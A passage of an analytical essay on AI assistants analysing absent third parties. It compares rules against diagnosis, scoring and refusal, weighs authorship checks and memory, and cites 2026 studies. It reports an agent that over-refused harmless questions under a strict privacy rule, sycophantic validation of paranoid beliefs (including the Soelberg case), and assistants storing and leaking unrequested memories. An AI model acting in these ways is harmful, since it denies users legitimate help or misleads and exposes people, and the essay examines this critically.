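A ban on diagnosing third parties handles request 3 well. The assistant can tell the man that it hurts when someone never apologises, and that people refuse to apologise for many reasons, without deciding whether his ex has a disorder. But most of what Jane Doe's ex allegedly sent around, such as an integrity score of 26% and the phrase "weaponized concern", wasn't diagnosis, so an assistant could write much of those reports without breaking the rule. It could also tell a manager that his employee is "low in resilience".

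The effect of this rule depends on what counts as diagnosing. If only "she has" and "she probably has" count, the assistant may tell the man that his ex "could well have" narcissistic personality disorder, and he will hear a diagnosis. If any mention of a possible disorder counts, the assistant can't tell a husband whose wife gets lost on familiar roads that this can be a sign of dementia, or tell a mother that a daughter who has stopped eating may have an eating disorder. The wife and the daughter differ from the ex because somebody can take them to a doctor, but the rule doesn't account for that difference.

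A diagnosis may not be the most dangerous part of an answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which is about people handing over their judgement to language models, gives the example of a user who believes her husband is a covert narcissist and is poisoning her. The assistant agrees that the narcissism is "consistent" with what she describes, calls the poisoning "very serious" and encourages her to leave immediately, without verifying anything. If it had left out the word "narcissist", it would have satisfied a ban on diagnosis and alarmed her just as much. It would have done better to suggest that she see a doctor that day and tell the doctor what she suspected. The doctor could test for poison, and could help if the fear turned out to be a symptom.

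Judging by output and use gets requests 4 and 6 right, and refusal is the only other rule that does. But judging by output and use can miss harmful answers given privately to the user. ChatGPT allegedly told Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, that she was surveilling him. No defender of the rule wants an assistant to say that, but the rule doesn't cover it because no score, dossier or report was involved.

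Private answers also tend to reach other people, even when there is no document to circulate. One participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of how young American adults use chatbots to cope with their emotions, described preparing to confront someone: "ChatGPT agrees, and I feel more confident." He would tell the other person that they could ask the chatbot too.

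In other cases the rule blocks documents that the assistant should help write. The woman in request 5 may want help putting two years of incidents in order for her lawyer. The man whose wife gets lost may want a page about her symptoms for a neurologist. Both documents are dossiers for other people to read about someone who hasn't agreed to them. The rule can allow them if it bans assessments of a person but not records of what happened, since neither the lawyer nor the neurologist needs the assistant's opinion of anyone's character.

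A user may want to score her own temperament for fun, and few people would object. If the rule makes an exception for her because she consents, as Anthropic's usage policy does, then it treats users and other people differently after all.

Qualified answers suit request 2 best. "Fine, do what you want" may mean that the boyfriend is hurt, or tired, or content to let her decide, and she can ask him which. But models can hedge and still favour one reading, as the responses that Yuan and colleagues collected often did. In the researchers' view, 63 of the 72 responses recommended an action that assumed a particular reading, including all 18 about work.

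Yuan and colleagues suggest that assistants should separate what the user reported from what the model infers, give several interpretations without rushing to rank them, and look for a response that protects the user whatever the other person meant. The last suggestion is the most useful, though the researchers may have applied it too strictly. They faulted Gemini for recommending "a direct, but gentle, conversation" with a friend who hadn't repaid a debt. That seems like good advice whether the friend forgot or was avoiding the subject.

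In request 5, offering other explanations can do harm. A woman whose partner keeps her bank card has already heard them, mostly from him. His motives may be unclear, but if her account is true, there is little doubt that he is controlling her. An assistant that hedges as much about the control as about the motives makes his conduct sound more excusable than it is. In requests 4 and 6, the caveats achieve almost nothing because the user can delete them before anyone else reads the report.

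None of the five rules handles all seven requests correctly, but rules (d) and (e) fail on different ones, so an assistant could follow both. It would acknowledge uncertainty about motives and disorders when answering private questions, speak plainly about conduct the user has reported, and refuse to write scores or assessments of people who haven't agreed to them. It could still mention dementia or an eating disorder as a possibility when the answer leads to an examination. This fits the earlier example about the harm from errors, in which a private warning was worthwhile at a much lower probability than a report.

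The combination still has a gap. The manager in request 6 could give up on the profile, ask twenty private questions about his employee, get a careful answer to each, and then decide against promoting her. Neither rule accounts for his power over her, so the assistant would have to consider it separately.

### When the user says the diary is theirs

Any rule that treats users and other people differently depends on the assistant being able to tell whether it is analyzing the user or someone else, and usually it can't. If a man pastes in his ex's diary and asks "What is wrong with me?", the assistant receives the same text as it would if he had written the diary himself.

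Under the refusal rule, he gets nothing if he tells the truth and a full analysis if he claims the diary is his. The lie also makes the answer worse for his ex, because an assistant that believes him has no reason to point out that she isn't there to explain herself, or to ask how he got her diary. Other people pretend that their own problems are someone else's. Someone ashamed of cutting herself may ask about "a friend" who does it, and an assistant that won't discuss third parties would turn her away.

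Software that recognises a person's writing may help with this, but only for some people. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from text she had never published, including some she wrote in high school. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), snippets of 150 words were enough. But the model couldn't identify people who hadn't published anything under their real names, and most people's former partners are presumably in that group.

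An assistant that remembers a user's earlier messages has an easier task, because it only needs to judge whether the same person wrote the diary. Even that judgement is generally unreliable. *AuthBench* (2026), a large multilingual test of how well models recognise authorship, found that the best scores "remain far from ceiling". People also write differently in a diary than when they ask for help with a spreadsheet.

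A fairly good checker would still accuse many honest people. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 pasted diaries belong to someone other than the user, and that a checker classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It would catch 45 of the 50, but it would also flag 95 of the 950 honest users. About two in three of its accusations would be false, and those users would hear that the diary they had just shared wasn't theirs. Checking would also be intrusive, because a tool that can identify whether the ex wrote a diary can also identify whether she wrote an anonymous post.

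The best reply to the verification problem is that a default can be useful even if nobody can enforce it. A pharmacist asks whether a medicine is for the customer or for someone else and takes the customer's word. Some customers lie, but the question still helps the pharmacist advise the rest correctly. Most people who ask an assistant about an ex say so, because they have no reason not to. With them, the assistant can ask what the ex would say and keep its conclusions modest. A user who has to pretend to be his ex to get an analysis of her may also notice what he is doing.

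How well this reply works depends on how much the default withholds. If an assistant refuses to say anything about other people, users gain a great deal by pretending to ask about themselves, and many will learn to do it. If it only adds a few questions and stops short of a diagnosis, they gain very little. The verification problem is therefore a strong objection to refusal but a weak one to mild differences in treatment. It hardly affects a ban on scored reports that also covers users who ask about themselves, because changing the name on the request would gain nothing. If the ban made an exception for consent, the man could submit his ex's messages as his own, get the score and put her name back in afterwards.

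### What a privacy instruction did in a shared virtual room

Even when nobody lies, the model has to apply its rule as the developer intended, and small changes in wording can have large side effects. In the most relevant experiment, *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (October 2026), Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki studied AI agents that share a virtual 3D room with two invented people. Each person had eight attributes, such as a job or a taste for spicy food. Four came up in the conversation, and the other four appeared only in a written profile. In 120 turns, one person asked the agent about the other.

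The researchers first varied which profiles the agent could read. When the open-weight model Qwen3.6 had only the questioner's profile, 3.3% of its answers contained an attribute that the other person hadn't mentioned, presumably by lucky guessing. When it had both profiles, the figure was 45.3%. For example, when Xenia asked what Astrid liked to do with her time, the agent told her that Astrid worked long hours on a farm and watched television shows, neither of which Astrid had mentioned.

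They then added one of two instructions. The milder one limited the agent to what a person had said aloud. The strict one added that each profile was confidential to its owner, and that if someone asked about anything unsaid, the agent should say it didn't know.

| Instruction | Revealed an unstated attribute when asked about one | Answered correctly about something said openly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 75.0% |
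| Use only what people said aloud | 24.4% | 61.5% |
| Profiles are confidential | 8.8% | 20.5% |

The milder instruction cut disclosure by about half, and correct answers fell by an amount small enough to be due to chance. The strict instruction, which told the agent to protect the profiles, nearly ended disclosure, but the agent also refused 22 of 39 questions about things the other person had already said in front of everyone.

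An assistant with a strict rule about third parties could also easily refuse harmless questions. A woman who pastes in a long exchange and asks when her boyfriend agreed to pay the rent isn't asking for psychological analysis, but a model trained to be cautious about third parties may not answer her. Developers testing such a rule should therefore measure the harmless questions it blocks as well as the intrusive answers it prevents.

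The experiment shows much less about interpretation. Al-Ratrout and colleagues measured whether the agent repeated facts from a file. They didn't ask it to work out what anyone felt or meant, so the percentages aren't rates of intrusive analysis. An instruction to use only what people have said aloud wouldn't prevent such analysis. An assistant could follow the instruction and still conclude from the boyfriend's message, "Fine, do what you want", that he is depressed.

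There are other reasons not to rely on the exact figures. The test of the instructions used one fairly small model, synthetic conversations and at most 80 questions of each kind, and many of the hidden attributes weren't sensitive. Another model decided which attributes each answer contained, though human annotators agreed with 91% of its judgements in a sample of 25. In a comparable experiment on interpretation, researchers would give a model the same pasted messages under each of the five rules, count the unsupported claims about motives, and check whether the model could still describe what the messages contained.

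### When separate questions become a file

All five rules apply to one request at a time, but a user may ask about the same person over several months. A woman might ask in March what her boyfriend's text meant, in April why he sleeps so badly, and in June whether he drinks too much. Even if each answer is cautious and private, an assistant that remembers all three has begun a psychological file that nobody requested on a man who has never used it.

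Assistants save a good deal that users haven't asked them to save. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT data of 80 volunteers. It found no user request to save anything in 96% of cases, and 52% of the memories contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure. These memories were about the users themselves, so the study gives no figure for other people, such as boyfriends and mothers. But *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), which tested five commercial assistants in chats with invented users, found that the assistants stored details about family and relationships, among other things.

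An assistant that saves its guesses can later treat them as facts. Most of the memories that Dash and colleagues checked were faithful to what the user had written, but some added an inference. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That is harmless and probably true. But a similar inference could turn "Why is my boyfriend so cold?" into a note that the boyfriend is cold, which would then affect the answer to every later question about him. Over time, the assistant might cite a pattern that consists mostly of its own earlier guesses.

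Some developers try to prevent this. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) compares the memory instructions of several assistants and AI companions. GAIA treats the user's statements as evidence and excludes the assistant's claims, while Miru stores the impressions the model forms during a conversation. GAIA's approach would help third parties more than users, because users can at least see some of what the assistant has written about them and object. The assistant could remember the girlfriend's report that her boyfriend forgot a birthday without also storing its own claim that he is "emotionally unavailable". Any mistakes in her account would remain, but the assistant wouldn't add its own judgments to it.

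Deleting the file may not erase all the information in it. Jarin and colleagues found that users could see about 20% fewer attributes than the assistants had stored, and that all five assistants still revealed some deleted information. In a separate trial, Gemini leaked stored details to an outside email recipient at a rate of 31.9%. So a user who regrets what she typed about her boyfriend can't be sure that it is gone, or that the assistant won't reveal it to someone else.

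Shared accounts expose the file to people the user knows, such as a parent or partner. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared accounts for AI services and interviewed 36. Thirty of the 36 admitted opening other people's chats despite agreeing not to look. One mother regretted reading what her child had written after a scolding. A man who had quarrelled with his girlfriend typed, "In this situation, isn't she the one at fault?" She saw it and told him she disagreed.

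The girlfriend could answer the accusation, but most people in her position can't. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) suggests that shared memories may need separate permissions, so that each participant can see and correct what concerns them. It points out that someone who lets an assistant read a shared calendar hasn't authorised it to infer how the other people in the calendar feel. Giving everyone under analysis a chance to respond could work well for the couple who asked ChatGPT to interpret them to each other, but in request 5 it would be as dangerous as a duty to notify the partner.

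*What should AI forget?* (2026) proposes a safer default, in which an assistant keeps potentially sensitive information out of its lasting memory unless there is a clear reason to retain it. This is meant to protect users, including from friends who get into their accounts, but it would also protect the people they discuss. It creates a problem in request 5, because coercive control is a pattern, and an assistant that forgets each incident is less likely to recognise it. The woman should therefore be able to ask the assistant to keep a record of what happened, and the assistant should first warn her that her partner may be able to read it. This differs from keeping a file without either of them knowing, because she has asked for the record.

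### What developers have built for people who aren't users

Chen and colleagues searched for studies of assistants that serve one user but end up involving others. They found 58, all but five from 2025 or 2026, and identified five ways this happens. People become directly involved when they share an assistant, when someone else's assistant deals with them on its user's behalf, or when separate users depend on the same servers or stored memory. People who don't use the assistant become involved when a user's messages and files describe them, or when a microphone or camera picks them up.

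The 58 studies yielded 118 separate risks, which the review sorts into five groups:

- The assistant confuses who said what, or speaks when nobody addressed it.
- Information about one person reaches another who shouldn't have it.
- The assistant makes a poor plan for a group, for example by overlooking somebody's preferences.
- It acts on the instructions of someone who lacks the authority to give them.
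- It disrupts relationships or social situations, as when people who share an account start to monitor each other.

The boyfriend in request 2 belongs mainly in the second group, people who appear in someone else's information. This group includes people the user knows, when an assistant combines traces from the user's emails, messages and calendar to draw sensitive conclusions about them. It is the less studied of the two kinds of non-user. Of the 123 instances of involvement that Chen and colleagues counted, only 8 concerned this group, while 15 concerned people whom an assistant sensed or affected nearby.

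Solutions are further behind. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the 118 risks and had only proposed one for another 70. The review found no response to the remaining 16. Most existing protections for non-users limit what a device captures, such as filters that leave out a bystander's voice or software that crops an image before uploading it. Those tools wouldn't help the boyfriend, because he sent the text himself and his girlfriend typed it into the assistant. Proposals that would help him more include limits on combining details that become sensitive together, and expiry dates for stored information.

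Chen and colleagues also suggest that assistants should keep track of whom each piece of information is about, so that one person's preferences or secrets don't get mixed up with another's. They warn that this could mean storing more information linked to identifiable people. The boyfriend may well be safer with stray remarks scattered through his girlfriend's chats than with an organized record under his own name.

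The numbers reflect what researchers have written about, not how often anything goes wrong, and about half of the studies were preprints. The review's aim was to collect risks, and it didn't systematically count benefits. Someone who wrote a rule from its list alone would consider what the partner in request 5 might lose if an assistant discussed him but overlook what the woman living with him would lose if the assistant refused.
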